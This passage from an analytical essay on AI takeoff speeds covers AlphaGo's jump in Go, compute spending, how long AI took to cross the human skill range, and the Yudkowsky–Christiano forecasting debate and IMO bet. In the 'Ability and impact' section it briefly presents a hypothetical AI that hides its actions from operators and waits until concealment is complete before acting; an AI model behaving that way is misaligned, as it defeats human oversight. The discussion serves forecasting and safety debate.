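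The same calculation can't be done for the step from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo, because Crazy Stone had no comparable training run and so there is no ratio to put into the formula. Extra hardware also improved the old method too little for any realistic purchase to make it superhuman. DeepMind's money mattered because a new method could make use of it.

Hex helps explain how an ordinary purchase of compute can look like many years of progress. Suppose a Hex program is trained with 100 times the compute of the previous best and gains 1,000 points. If compute in the field had been growing fivefold a year, the old trend was 350 points a year, and the new program represents about three years of progress. Suppose instead that budgets had been flat and programs had improved only because computing became cheaper. Carey estimates that the price of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the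 old trend would have been between about 40 and 125 points a year. The same purchase would then represent 8 to 24 years of progress, even though the technology is the same. Before AlphaGo, Go was much closer to the second case, which may be why AlphaGo could be ten years ahead in Go while being no more than about two years ahead of AI in general on compute.

DeepMind needed so much computing power partly because it was first. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that AlphaZero had reached AlphaGo Zero's level one year later with an eighth of the compute. By contrast, the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images had halved only every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown compare AI research to the "tick-tock" pattern in chip-making, because a new ability takes a great deal of compute when it first appears and much less after refinements. The one-year interval is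 doubtful, because it is measured to AlphaZero's publication in *Science*, and DeepMind had first described the program less than two months after AlphaGo Zero. But Wu's KataGo shows the same pattern, since by early 2019 it had overtaken Facebook's program with about a fiftieth of the training compute.

If costs fall by a factor of eight or more in a year or so, a laboratory with a much smaller budget could have matched AlphaGo Zero perhaps a year or two later. That suggests heavy spending brought the result forward by much less than ten years, which is how far ahead of the trend in Go it was. This probably understates the effect of the spending, since Wu and others knew from DeepMind's success that the method was worth refining. Hernandez and Brown also warn that such comparisons miss the largest advances. When an ability first appears, new ideas may already have made it feasible, though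 still expensive, so there is no earlier cost to measure the saving against.

The effect of staff is harder to assess than that of chips. Facebook is also a rich company, but only one or two people built its Go program, which reached just 5 dan on 64 GPUs, while AlphaGo was close to Fan Hui's strength on a single machine with eight. Access to such hardware was clearly not enough. Yet once DeepMind had published its method, one main developer could produce a superhuman program. The large expert team seems to have mattered much more for discovering the method than for repeating it.

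### Shah and Kokotajlo on jumps in spending

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 for separating jumps in spending from jumps in technology. In the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he objected to calling GPT-3 a discontinuity. If a laboratory gets better results by putting more resources into a known scaling law, he wrote, then any jump comes from the resources. Forecasters can model investment to see whether it is likely to jump. He gave AlphaGo as an example.

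The principle suits GPT-3 much better than AlphaGo. OpenAI had published its scaling law four months before GPT-3, and someone who knew the budget could have used the law to work out the loss. With hindsight one can say that money could buy some of AlphaGo's strength, but in 2015 nobody had a formula for predicting a Go rating from DeepMind's budget. Jones's formula came more than five years later, and it was for another game and a later algorithm.

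Daniel Kokotajlo replied that several of the discontinuities on AI Impacts' list had come from sudden investment. He also thought that Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI progress assumed without argument that there would be no such jump. As far as he could remember, Cotra had not checked whether any major actor might be running a secret Manhattan Project for AI.

Shah answered by imagining that the United States had been running such a project for five years, at a total cost of about $1 trillion, and would finish it the next day. The largest AI projects then cost around $100 million, so this would be a leap of four orders of magnitude. At the tenfold annual growth reported in OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, the project would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Kokotajlo accepted the distinction and said he had misread Shah.

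The growth rate in this calculation was already out of date. At fivefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase in compute takes 5.7 years, which is still below the threshold. The jump would be larger if measured in money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes ten and a half years. Since performance depends on compute, 5.7 years is the better figure for what the project could do, so Shah's conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin than he thought.

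There is also a limit to how much anyone can spend, so the largest jump that money can buy shrinks as routine spending on the largest AI projects rises. Carey estimated AlphaGo Zero's total computing cost at about $10 million, and supposed that the US government could devote at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, to a single experiment. In 2018, the government could therefore have spent up to 20,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero cost. Eight years of growth at 2.4-fold a year would multiply project costs by about 1,100 and reduce that ratio to roughly 20, or somewhat more if AlphaGo Zero was expensive for its date.

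Kokotajlo's point is still right about consequences. A Go professional in 2016 faced an equally strong opponent whether AlphaGo's strength came from spending or from new ideas. AI Impacts' measure doesn't depend on the source of a jump either, so AlphaGo should stay on a list of discontinuities even if its jump came only from spending, though that would be a reason to expect the next jump somewhere else.

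### Christiano on a change of investor

In the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano made a similar argument about who does the work. He said you "pull an AlphaGo" when a large laboratory takes the record from an individual programmer. He thought even that produced a jump of only a few years, though he later raised his estimate for AlphaGo Zero to about ten. He proposed plotting Elo against research spending as well as time, and expected most reasonable curves to predict AlphaGo Zero's strength roughly correctly. He admitted he didn't know in much detail what had happened in board games, so this was closer to a prediction than to an account of the evidence.

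In hindsight, this explanation fits both the large jump in Go and the small one in chess. But Christiano gave no figures for spending on Go, and without them the curve could have almost any shape.

His argument about the future depends on spending on general AI being already high and rising steadily when the decisive systems arrive. He put investment at perhaps $1 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to grow until a shortage of skilled people became the main limit. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending on research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

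Yudkowsky objected that spending reacts to results. He wrote that the slightly weaker AI that exists beforehand may not persuade a company's board to put $100 million into scaling up. A small technical improvement could then set off a large jump in investment, which a forecaster who treats spending as a trend independent of results would miss.

The record on compute gives this objection some support. Forecasts that extrapolated OpenAI's trend from 2018 were about 100 times too high within three years, so spending is harder to model than Shah suggested. In 2018 Carey calculated that economic limits would end the trend within 3.5 to 10 years, but growth stalled long before anyone reached those limits. At fivefold growth a year, however, a hundredfold increase takes less than three years. An error of that size would matter a great deal to anyone planning around a date, but it is much smaller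 than a ten-year discontinuity.

These limits apply to the largest training runs in AI as a whole, including GPT-3's. They are much weaker for a technique or task that has received little funding, because a company can multiply spending on it a hundredfold without changing its total budget much, which is roughly what DeepMind did in Go.

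## How long AI took to pass from beginner to beyond the best humans

Whether a jump of a thousand Elo points takes a program past every human player or leaves it among the amateurs depends on how far apart weak and strong human players are. Yudkowsky thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model* he draws intelligence as a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left-hand end, the last two almost touching. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. An AI that moved along this line at a steady pace would spend a long time below human level and then pass from the village idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly.

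The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far to the right. Christiano also expected a slower crossing than Yudkowsky did, predicting in 2021 that AI would take years rather than decades to move through the human range on many tasks. He suggested measuring how long AI takes to go from the level of the top 10,000 chess players to that of the top ten, or from the work of an engineer paid $50,000 a year to that of one paid $500,000.

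Yudkowsky thought such a measure would favour him. He expected that once Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, was replacing most programmers earning $50,000, it would very soon replace better-paid ones. He also predicted that the time programs took to get from first managing a narrow task to beating the best humans would keep shrinking, as he believed it had from chess to Go. But he worried that if somebody collected the times and found them shrinking, both men would say they had expected it. AI Impacts had published several such times eleven months earlier.

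### Times for five tasks

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to best human | Further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) | 14 years |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) | 3 years |
| English draughts | – | over 30 years | – |
| StarCraft | – | about 20 years, to high professional level | – |
| Recognising images | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | 5 years |

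(The figures for draughts and for StarCraft, a video game of war strategy, come from AI Impacts (2020).)

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the human range to run from a rating of 800, typical of an adult beginner, to 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The start date is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from an unsourced diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which puts a machine at about 800 in 1957. Another unsourced graph has a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, several years before the first complete chess program. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's date because he seemed more reliable and because the later date was more cautious, giving a shorter crossing.

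The period ends in 2006, when the chess program Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish list, above Kasparov's 2,851, which was then the highest rating any human had achieved. AI Impacts did not use Deep Blue's 1997 win, because winning one match does not prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. Using that win would shorten the period to 40 years. The Swedish ratings come from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ratings.

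AI Impacts' summary gives 11 years from when programs passed the best humans to the strongest play then known, but its dates for these, 2006 and 2020, are 14 years apart. The top rating rose by 656 points in those 14 years, or about 47 a year, so programs improved at much the same pace as they had within the human range, where they gained about 43 a year.

By these figures, human chess players differ greatly in skill. A rating gap of 2,082 means that a beginner should score about one point in 160,000 games against Carlsen at his peak. Programs took half a century to cover that gap, though Yudkowsky may be right that the two players' brains hardly differ in design.

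It is less clear when Go programs reached the level of human beginners. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses estimates from David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, and from a Go wiki. These suggest that programs were already better than beginners by 1987, but nobody knows how well the first program, from 1968, played.

Grace dates the point when AI surpassed the best human Go players to 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, but the match had only three games, so Grace also considered AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 of its 100 games against the May version, odds of about eight to one. If the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, odds of about one to eight, then AlphaGo Zero should have been at least his equal. The 11% assumption is very cautious, since AlphaGo had already been beating top professionals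 consistently.

AI crossed the human range faster in image recognition than in any other task on the list. The test allows five guesses at what a picture shows, and only one has to be correct. Researchers at AI Impacts and a few of their friends, five untrained people in all, took the test and had a median error rate of 19%. For the top of the range, the researchers used the better of two people who had studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images. That person had an error rate of 5.1%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AlexNet passed the untrained group in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and that another network passed the trained person in 2015 with 4.5%.

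Both of those human levels are doubtful. The best of the five untrained people had an error rate of only 11%, which AlexNet did not match, so using that score as the beginner level would make the crossing even shorter. Hardly anybody practises labelling images, whereas millions of people have played chess, some of them all their lives, and Carlsen is the best of them. The image test had only two trained people, and the better one was probably well short of what a dedicated human could achieve. The crossing took only three years partly because the range between the two levels was so narrow.

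### Five months or thirty years in Go

People often describe AI's victory in Go as happening almost overnight, and with the right choice of dates it did.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner level (before 1987) | Beating Fan Hui (October 2015) | over 28 years |
| Strong amateur, 5 dan (2011) | Beating Fan Hui (October 2015) | about 4 years |
| Beating Fan Hui (October 2015) | Beating Lee Sedol (March 2016) | 5 months |
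| Beating Fan Hui (October 2015) | Beating Ke Jie (May 2017) | 19 months |
| AlphaGo Zero's first random moves | Passing the version that beat Lee Sedol | 36 hours of training |

The five-month figure starts with a program that could already beat a professional, so it leaves out almost the whole human range. A complete beginner ranks at 30 kyu, and the best programs before AlphaGo had reached 6 dan, 35 ranks higher. The best humans were another three ranks up if one treats a top professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, or about seven if one converts Lee Sedol's estimated Elo rating into stones. AlphaGo therefore covered between a twelfth and a sixth of the distance from beginner to champion.

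Go players know from experience that programs were strong years before AlphaGo. Zen was already a 5-dan amateur in 2011, better than the vast majority of players, and some Go players practised against it. By one player's account, it was a useful training partner by 2014 even for people preparing to qualify as professionals. Lee Sedol still expected to beat AlphaGo after its win over Fan Hui, and he may well have been right about the version that existed then.

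In 1997 the Go program Handtalk was already far stronger than an adult beginner. It won a prize that year for beating an eleven-year-old after receiving an 11-stone head start. A longer version of the story starts from that win and has Go programs going from weaker than a child to stronger than anyone in about eighteen years, but the children Handtalk played that year were trainee professionals.

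The final stage was still fast. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional Go player in an even game, but twenty months later professionals had no realistic chance against the best program. The change was more gradual for ordinary club players, who would have lost to the best programs years before AlphaGo and might have watched them improve for a decade before that.

The 36 hours in the last row are how long one finished design took to train, while the other rows show how fast people found better designs. Yudkowsky's view that the human range is narrow fits AlphaGo Zero's training well, because the program went from beginner to champion without anyone changing its design, but it does not fit the previous thirty years of work.

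### GPT-3 above and below the human range

Chess and Go give each player a single rating, so a program can pass a given person on a particular date. GPT-3 had no such date because its ability relative to people varied by task. It produced text faster than people can type and answered general-knowledge questions better than most people could from memory, but it often failed at three-digit addition, which a child who has learned to carry digits can do reliably.

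People have nevertheless tried to place the GPT models on Yudkowsky's line. One person later placed GPT-2 (2019) roughly at the chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) somewhat above the village idiot. If that step took four years and the remaining distance to Einstein is tiny by comparison, an AI equal to Einstein should have followed within about a year. The same person thought this very unlikely and doubted that Yudkowsky believed it either.

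The calculation depends on labels that nobody can assign with confidence. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3 was neither as smart nor as deeply general as a chimpanzee, but was better than one at a wide variety of problems that can be put into text. GPT-3 therefore belongs at different places on the line for different abilities. This is a problem for both his argument and the objection, because a prediction about how fast AI will move between two points is hard to test if an AI system has no single position.

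One could instead time each task separately, but the necessary human scores are often missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a project to compare machines with people in five areas, including poker and image classification. It reports that researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so those programs could not be compared with beginners or average people. On other tasks, machines and people differed more in how they performed than in how well, so the project turned to describing the kinds of error each made.

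Even with complete data, the time AI takes to pass from beginner to beyond the best humans in general ability would depend on which tasks are counted. If the period starts when AI first beats people at any task, it has already lasted many decades, because machines surpassed everyone at arithmetic long before GPT-3. If it starts when one system outperforms an average person at most mental work, it had not yet begun when GPT-3 was released.

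### Competitive programming, 2022 to 2025

Programming contests avoid some of these difficulties, because many people attempt the same problems under the same rules and the organisers rank them all. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median entrant in online contests. In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). AI went from the middle of the field to the top in about three and a half years.

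Chess programs took much longer to improve by a comparable amount. AI Impacts cites 1,500 as the rating of an average player, and the leading program on the Swedish list had only just passed that level in 1984. Programs took another 22 years to pass the best human. Even with Deep Blue's win in 1997 as the endpoint, they took 13 years.

The programming figures have their own weaknesses. They come from two different kinds of contest, one for individuals and one for teams of students, and some of the world's strongest programmers are not students. The machine and the best team were only one problem apart. The median contest entrant is also far better at programming than the median person, who cannot program at all, so the three and a half years leave out the lower part of the human range.

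Contest problems are short and a computer can check the answers, but Christiano and Yudkowsky were mainly arguing about paid work. Christiano proposed measuring progress from the level of a $50,000 engineer to that of a $500,000 one, whose work includes deciding what to build and keeping a large system working for years. A machine could outperform every human contestant and still be only partway between those two levels.

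### Which view the times favour

The board games support Christiano's view. If the human range were tiny compared with the range below it, programs should have taken much longer to reach beginner level than to get from there to champion level. Chess programs seem to have played like beginners as soon as they could play at all, then took 49 years to pass the champions. Go programs took less than 19 years to reach beginner level and more than 30 to get from there to champion level. Only image recognition shows the pattern that Yudkowsky's line suggests, with over 14 years below human level and 3 years within the human range.

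Yudkowsky could fairly reply that these tasks leave out the lower part of his scale, since no mouse or chimpanzee plays chess, and that he was comparing whole minds, while early chess programs had nothing like a mind. But he could not then use chess and Go as evidence of how quickly AI will cross the human range in general, as he did in his prediction about shrinking times.

The evidence so far fits that prediction. AI took 49 years to cross the human range in chess, a little over 30 in Go, and only a few in image recognition. It also took only a few years to cross the upper half of the range in competitive programming. However, the way AI Impacts collected its times exaggerates the trend toward faster crossings. It published them in 2020, so a task on which AI reached beginner level in 2012 could be included only if the crossing took eight years or less. Slower tasks from the same period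 were left out because AI had not yet finished crossing the range.

Shorter crossings also fit Christiano's forecast. He told Yudkowsky that chess and Go had both taken decades to go from strong amateur to best human, and he expected later cases to take years. He somewhat exaggerated the older times. Go programs needed only about five or six years after Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, and the Swedish list suggests about sixteen years for chess if a strong amateur means a rating of 2,000. Programming took three and a half years, which is well within Christiano's forecast but also shorter than either game, as Yudkowsky predicted. Both men had foreseen that their forecasts would be hard to tell apart, and the recent cases do little to show which was better.

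### Crossing times and trend breaks

AI can pass from beginner to beyond the best humans quickly without a discontinuous jump. The time this takes is the width of the human skill range divided by the average yearly gain, whereas a discontinuity depends on how far one advance exceeds the progress expected from the earlier rate.

Suppose the human range in some game is 2,000 points wide. If programs gain 50 points every year, they cross it in 40 years with no break in the trend. If they gain 50 points a year for 20 years and then one program adds 1,000 points at once, the crossing takes 20 years and includes a 20-year discontinuity. If they gain 1,000 points every year, they cross it in two years, again with no break in the trend.

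The real cases are just as varied. Chess AI passed through the human range very slowly, with no jump worth ten years of progress on the Swedish list. Go AI was also slow, but it made a jump of about ten years near the top. Image recognition passed through the range quickly. It had no ten-year jump either, even though AlexNet cut the error rate to 16.4% after every team in the 2010 and 2011 competitions had got at least a quarter of the images wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

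The crossing times therefore cannot show whether Christiano is right that strong systems will have slightly weaker predecessors. Image classifiers had close predecessors and still went from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one in three years. In competitive programming, the 2022 and 2025 results would be the same whether AI had improved steadily between them or made most of the gain in the final month, so distinguishing the two requires the scores of the models in between.

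## What these results can show about AI takeoff

AlphaGo Zero was probably about ten years ahead of the old trend in Go. To conclude from this that takeoff will be sudden, one also has to believe that:

- the jump came from the nature of AI methods, and not from how few people had worked on Go
- developers will reach general AI by a similar jump, without a series of slightly weaker systems first
- a jump in ability will cause a jump in what AI does to the world.

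GPT-3's loss was close to the scaling law, and chess ratings rose steadily for decades. To conclude from this that takeoff will be gradual, one has to believe that:

- the steady measure tracks the abilities that matter
- the trend will hold when AI does most of the research
- steady gains in ability will have steady effects.

These systems provide some evidence about the first claim in each list, but it doesn't support either claim very well. The method that gained about ten years of progress in Go gained at most one year in chess, so neglect of Go probably explains much of the jump. GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped even though loss fell smoothly, so a measure that improves steadily can miss an ability that people care about. The remaining claims are about conditions that none of these systems met.

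### Games and feedback

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run, and the rules determined the winner of each one. Few kinds of work provide so much reliable feedback so quickly. If an AI doing research had to run 4.9 million experiments that each took a day, it would need 490 days even with 10,000 running at once, though a better learner might need far fewer experiments. The speed of AlphaGo Zero's training is therefore a guide only to fields where a program can practise quickly and get reliable feedback.

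Mathematics and programming increasingly meet that condition, because a proof checker or a set of tests can check an answer, much as the rules of Go determine who won. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration since 2024 in these same two fields. AI research meets the condition only in part. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but finding out whether a new training method improves a very large model may require training one.

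### Ability and impact

AlphaGo Zero had almost no direct effect on the economy, so it can't show whether a jump in ability causes a jump in impact. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued that AI ability can grow for a long time without a similar growth in impact. He said that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save little time.

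He also gave an example in which a small gain in ability changes behaviour completely. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to wait, because they would probably catch it. If it could hide everything, it could act, even though its ability to conceal things might have improved smoothly between those two levels.

Christiano thought housing and medicine, Yudkowsky's examples of slow-changing industries, mattered little to the early stages of an AI boom. He thought chips, data centres, solar panels and factory equipment mattered much more, and that companies could usually improve those without waiting years for approval. Cotra added that Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its own chips. These points are a good answer to the claim that regulation would keep AI's effects small, but they don't address the example about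 concealment, which involves no regulator.

### Self-improvement

None of the four landmark systems redesigned itself. Even in AlphaGo Zero, engineers had set the design and the network's learning rule in advance.

Extrapolating a trend through takeoff is risky for this reason. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a partly imagined argument between Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked why designers who thought a million times faster than people would still need a year and a half for each new generation. At that speed, a year and a half of thought takes 47 seconds. Building the chips would take longer, but the old pace depended on human designers, and there is no reason to expect it to continue without them.

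Christiano does not extrapolate in Kurzweil's way. He expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, and progress to accelerate as the mediocre kind gets better. He suggested that AI's output might double once a year until AI took over the research, and that the next doublings might take six months, then three, and so on. If each took half as long as the one before, the total would be

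6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

In principle, any number of doublings could fit into that year, though physical limits would cap the number. So takeoff could seem abrupt to most people even if the continuous view is right.

Cotra stated the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano more clearly by asking how long a given AI would take to improve itself to superintelligence with no human help. A pocket calculator never would, but an AI above some level of ability could do it in a finite time. Yudkowsky expects the first AI that can do this to need a fairly short time. Christiano expects the first one to need a very long time, and the time needed to fall after that, perhaps by half every year. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would appear about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would reach superintelligence long before the faster one existed.

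Both men agreed that GPT-3 would never reach that point, however long it ran, and the same is plainly true of the Go and chess programs. These systems therefore provide no direct evidence about how the time needed falls once it is finite.

### Innovation and industry

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff mainly because of a distinction he draws between innovation and industry, which applies to technology in general. An innovation starts with a few people and usually works badly at first. If it turns out to be valuable, many more people join in and use up the easy improvements, after which progress consists of many small steps. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then there was an aircraft industry. He thought deep learning had already reached the industry stage by 2021. He said that translation, image recognition and self-driving cars were all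 improving through long, slow effort, while the big jumps came in areas where few people worked.

He applies the same reasoning to new methods, which usually start out worse than the old ones but improve faster. Suppose the old method scores 100 on some test and gains 10% a year, while the new one scores 25 and doubles every year. The new method takes the lead after about two years and four months. In a neglected field nobody notices it until then, but in a valuable field investors are already watching when it scores 25, and a forecaster can work out when it will take the lead.

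One critic objected that whether a field counts as neglected depends on where one draws its boundary. In 1903 few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but balloons and airships had attracted plenty of effort. After any jump, a defender of the theory can define the field narrowly enough to call it neglected. Christiano replied that if surprises of this kind were common, they would also account for much of the progress in rockets, solar panels and semiconductors, and he thought they accounted for very little of it. He did not rule them out for AI, and put the chance of something as extreme as Yudkowsky expects at perhaps 10% to 20%.

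### The Wright Flyer and the atomic pile

Yudkowsky answered that many people may be working in a field with few or none of them working on the right approach. The world spent far more on vehicles of all kinds than the Wright brothers spent on their aeroplane. Governments spent enormous sums on weapons before physicists built the first atomic pile in 1942. In 2015 companies were investing billions in better software, but nobody else had a team of about 15 people using a large company's hardware to try to build a system just like AlphaGo. He wrote that advances very often occur "in places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap." On this view, even if AI were a trillion-dollar industry, the decisive system could still be an odd prototype outside the mainstream.

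He suggested a reason investors might miss it. For most of history, someone who wanted a fast animal would have done better breeding cheetahs than betting on humans, who outran cheetahs only once they could build vehicles. General intelligence gave no advantage in a race until there was a great deal of it. Christiano answered that this comparison leaves out the most important thing about AI, which is that a general system that is useless as a racing robot may still be very good at helping engineers design one. Companies would pay for that help years before the system could take over anything.

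Christiano pointed out that the United States, which built the atomic bomb after years of work, was outspending every other country. It accounted for about 35% of world munitions spending during World War II, and the Manhattan Project took a couple of percent of the world total. He considered the bomb the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. His argument is a fair account of who develops such a technology first, but the spending didn't make progress smooth, since nuclear weapons were still the largest modern discontinuity that AI Impacts found.

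Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, the atomic bomb and human evolution as examples of sudden change, while Christiano cites chess engines, ships and the Industrial Revolution as examples of gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Both sets of examples are accurate, but they don't show which set AI belongs in.

In November 2021, researchers published EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. The result became a small test of Christiano's view of current AI, which Yudkowsky at first said it falsified, if true. Gwern then estimated that MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano guessed that programs had become about four times more efficient in one earlier year and twice as efficient in the next, so another factor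 of four did not astonish him. He added that hardly anyone had been working on the problem.

Yudkowsky replied that if big jumps can happen wherever people have not pushed hard for two years, the path to general AI might run through such an area. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything that led to AI able to transform the world to have received more work than language models had by 2021. He also ranked several fields by how crowded they were, with EfficientZero's field near the bottom and the language modelling and computer vision of 2021 near the top. He said that a major AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. The ranking makes his view much easier to test, because he can't decide afterwards that a field was neglected.

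### The quarrel over credit

Much of the 2021 debate was about who had been right so far. Yudkowsky wrote that people who accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 were "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2" (the last is DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes). He put readers persuaded by Christiano's essay in the same group. Christiano objected that nobody can claim a better record without having predicted something different. He offered to bet on almost any AI-related subject Yudkowsky chose, including benchmark scores, the revenue of coding tools and the size of industries.

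Yudkowsky mostly declined, saying that he didn't know much about the period before the end and that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the place where a trend would break. He had not disagreed when skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. He expected some trends to break but didn't know which, so a fair bet would have to cover a portfolio of them. He also asked whether Christiano had said in advance that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano offered to search his old comments but gave no example before the conversation moved on.

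Christiano was right that someone who accepted the same odds as everyone else can't claim the result as a victory for a distinctive theory. A portfolio would be the proper test, as Yudkowsky said, but neither of them drew one up.

How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on view A / chance of the result on view B)

Suppose the discontinuous view gives any benchmark a 30% chance of a large jump and the continuous view gives it 20%. A jump then multiplies the odds in favour of the discontinuous view by 1.5, which takes someone from 50% to 60%. A benchmark that stays on trend multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875. One jump and three steady trends give

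1.5 × 0.875³ ≈ 1.0

so the reader should end up where they began. A person who hears only about the jump will think the discontinuous view has won a point, and a person who looks only at the steady trends will think the opposite.

Bets on unlikely events also need to be numerous. Christiano considered a set of eight events, to each of which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky 12%. Christiano would gain a factor of two if none of them happened, and Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.6 if exactly one did. They eventually agreed to bet on one event.

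### The Mathematical Olympiad

That event was an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Christiano first put the probability at about 1% for 2024 and under 4% by the end of 2025. After looking through ten years of problems, he found that four correct solutions out of six were often enough for gold, which made a lucky year more likely. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the final terms, which covered any AI built before that year's contest, in any year from 2022 to 2025, and working under the contest's time limits.

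| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in 2022–2025 | under 8% | over 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

(The ratios treat the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%.)

In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. There was some argument about the terms because Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano commented on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he hoped its resolution would depend on an AI built before the contest, which was what he had meant to predict. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

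Yudkowsky therefore won what Christiano had called one bit of credit, a factor of two, although Yudkowsky had still thought a gold less likely than not. Christiano had also written in advance that a gold might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. He reasoned that a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff more than the slow, smooth scaling of models does.

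In the same post, Christiano listed several things the bet would hardly test. One was whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because theorem proving had received little investment. That caveat weakened when the winning systems turned out to be general language models, which come from the most crowded part of AI. But the scores don't look like a leap either. DeepMind's systems had reached 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026). Christiano seems to have been wrong more about how fast AI would improve at mathematics than about whether weaker systems would come first.

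He did better on a second forecast, in which he put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem by 2025 at under 4%. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case he used problem 3. In 2024 DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system did not solve it. In 2025 both gold-medal systems failed on problem 6. The forecast was correct, but it would have been wrong if he had always used problem 6 and set no time limit.

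After the 2025 result, a commenter argued in *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* that the gold had been on trend. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI can complete 80% of the time. For OpenAI's model o3 the answer was 20 minutes. The commenter allowed nine months of further progress, six of them for the delay between a laboratory's best model and its public one, and assumed that the time doubled every three months:

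20 × 2³ = 160 minutes

Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the calculated time appears to be more than long enough. But the commenter assumed a doubling time shorter than the usual four months, because answers in mathematics are easier to check. With a four-month doubling time the result is 95 minutes, and without the six-month delay it is 40. The calculation also starts from a 2025 model, so nobody could have made it in 2021. Another commenter said the phrase "was predictable" made them suspicious, and Yudkowsky had complained about this kind of hindsight.

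### Codex, investment and Nvidia

In 2021 Christiano guessed that OpenAI's Codex would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year in value and then double annually. Doubling annually from $10 million at the end of 2021 gives $160 million at the end of 2025. Anysphere, which makes the coding editor Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Anthropic announced in December that annualised revenue from its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached the same figure, and in February 2026 that it was above $2.5 billion.

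Two products alone were therefore earning more than 12 times what Christiano's guess implied for Codex. Growth from $10 million to $2 billion in four years is nearly fourfold a year. He was forecasting one product, not the whole market, but that doesn't explain such a large difference.

Yudkowsky gets little credit for predicting the growth, because he had said he would have no right to be surprised whether Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. But he chose well when he said that, if he had to bet on a big jump in income somewhere, he would pick a lightly regulated business such as Codex. Claude Code reached $1 billion about six months after its general release. That was a jump for one product, but less of a jump for coding tools as a whole, because GitHub had been selling an assistant based on Codex since 2022 and Cursor was already earning large sums. Weaker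 products came first, as Christiano expected, but the market grew much faster than he expected.

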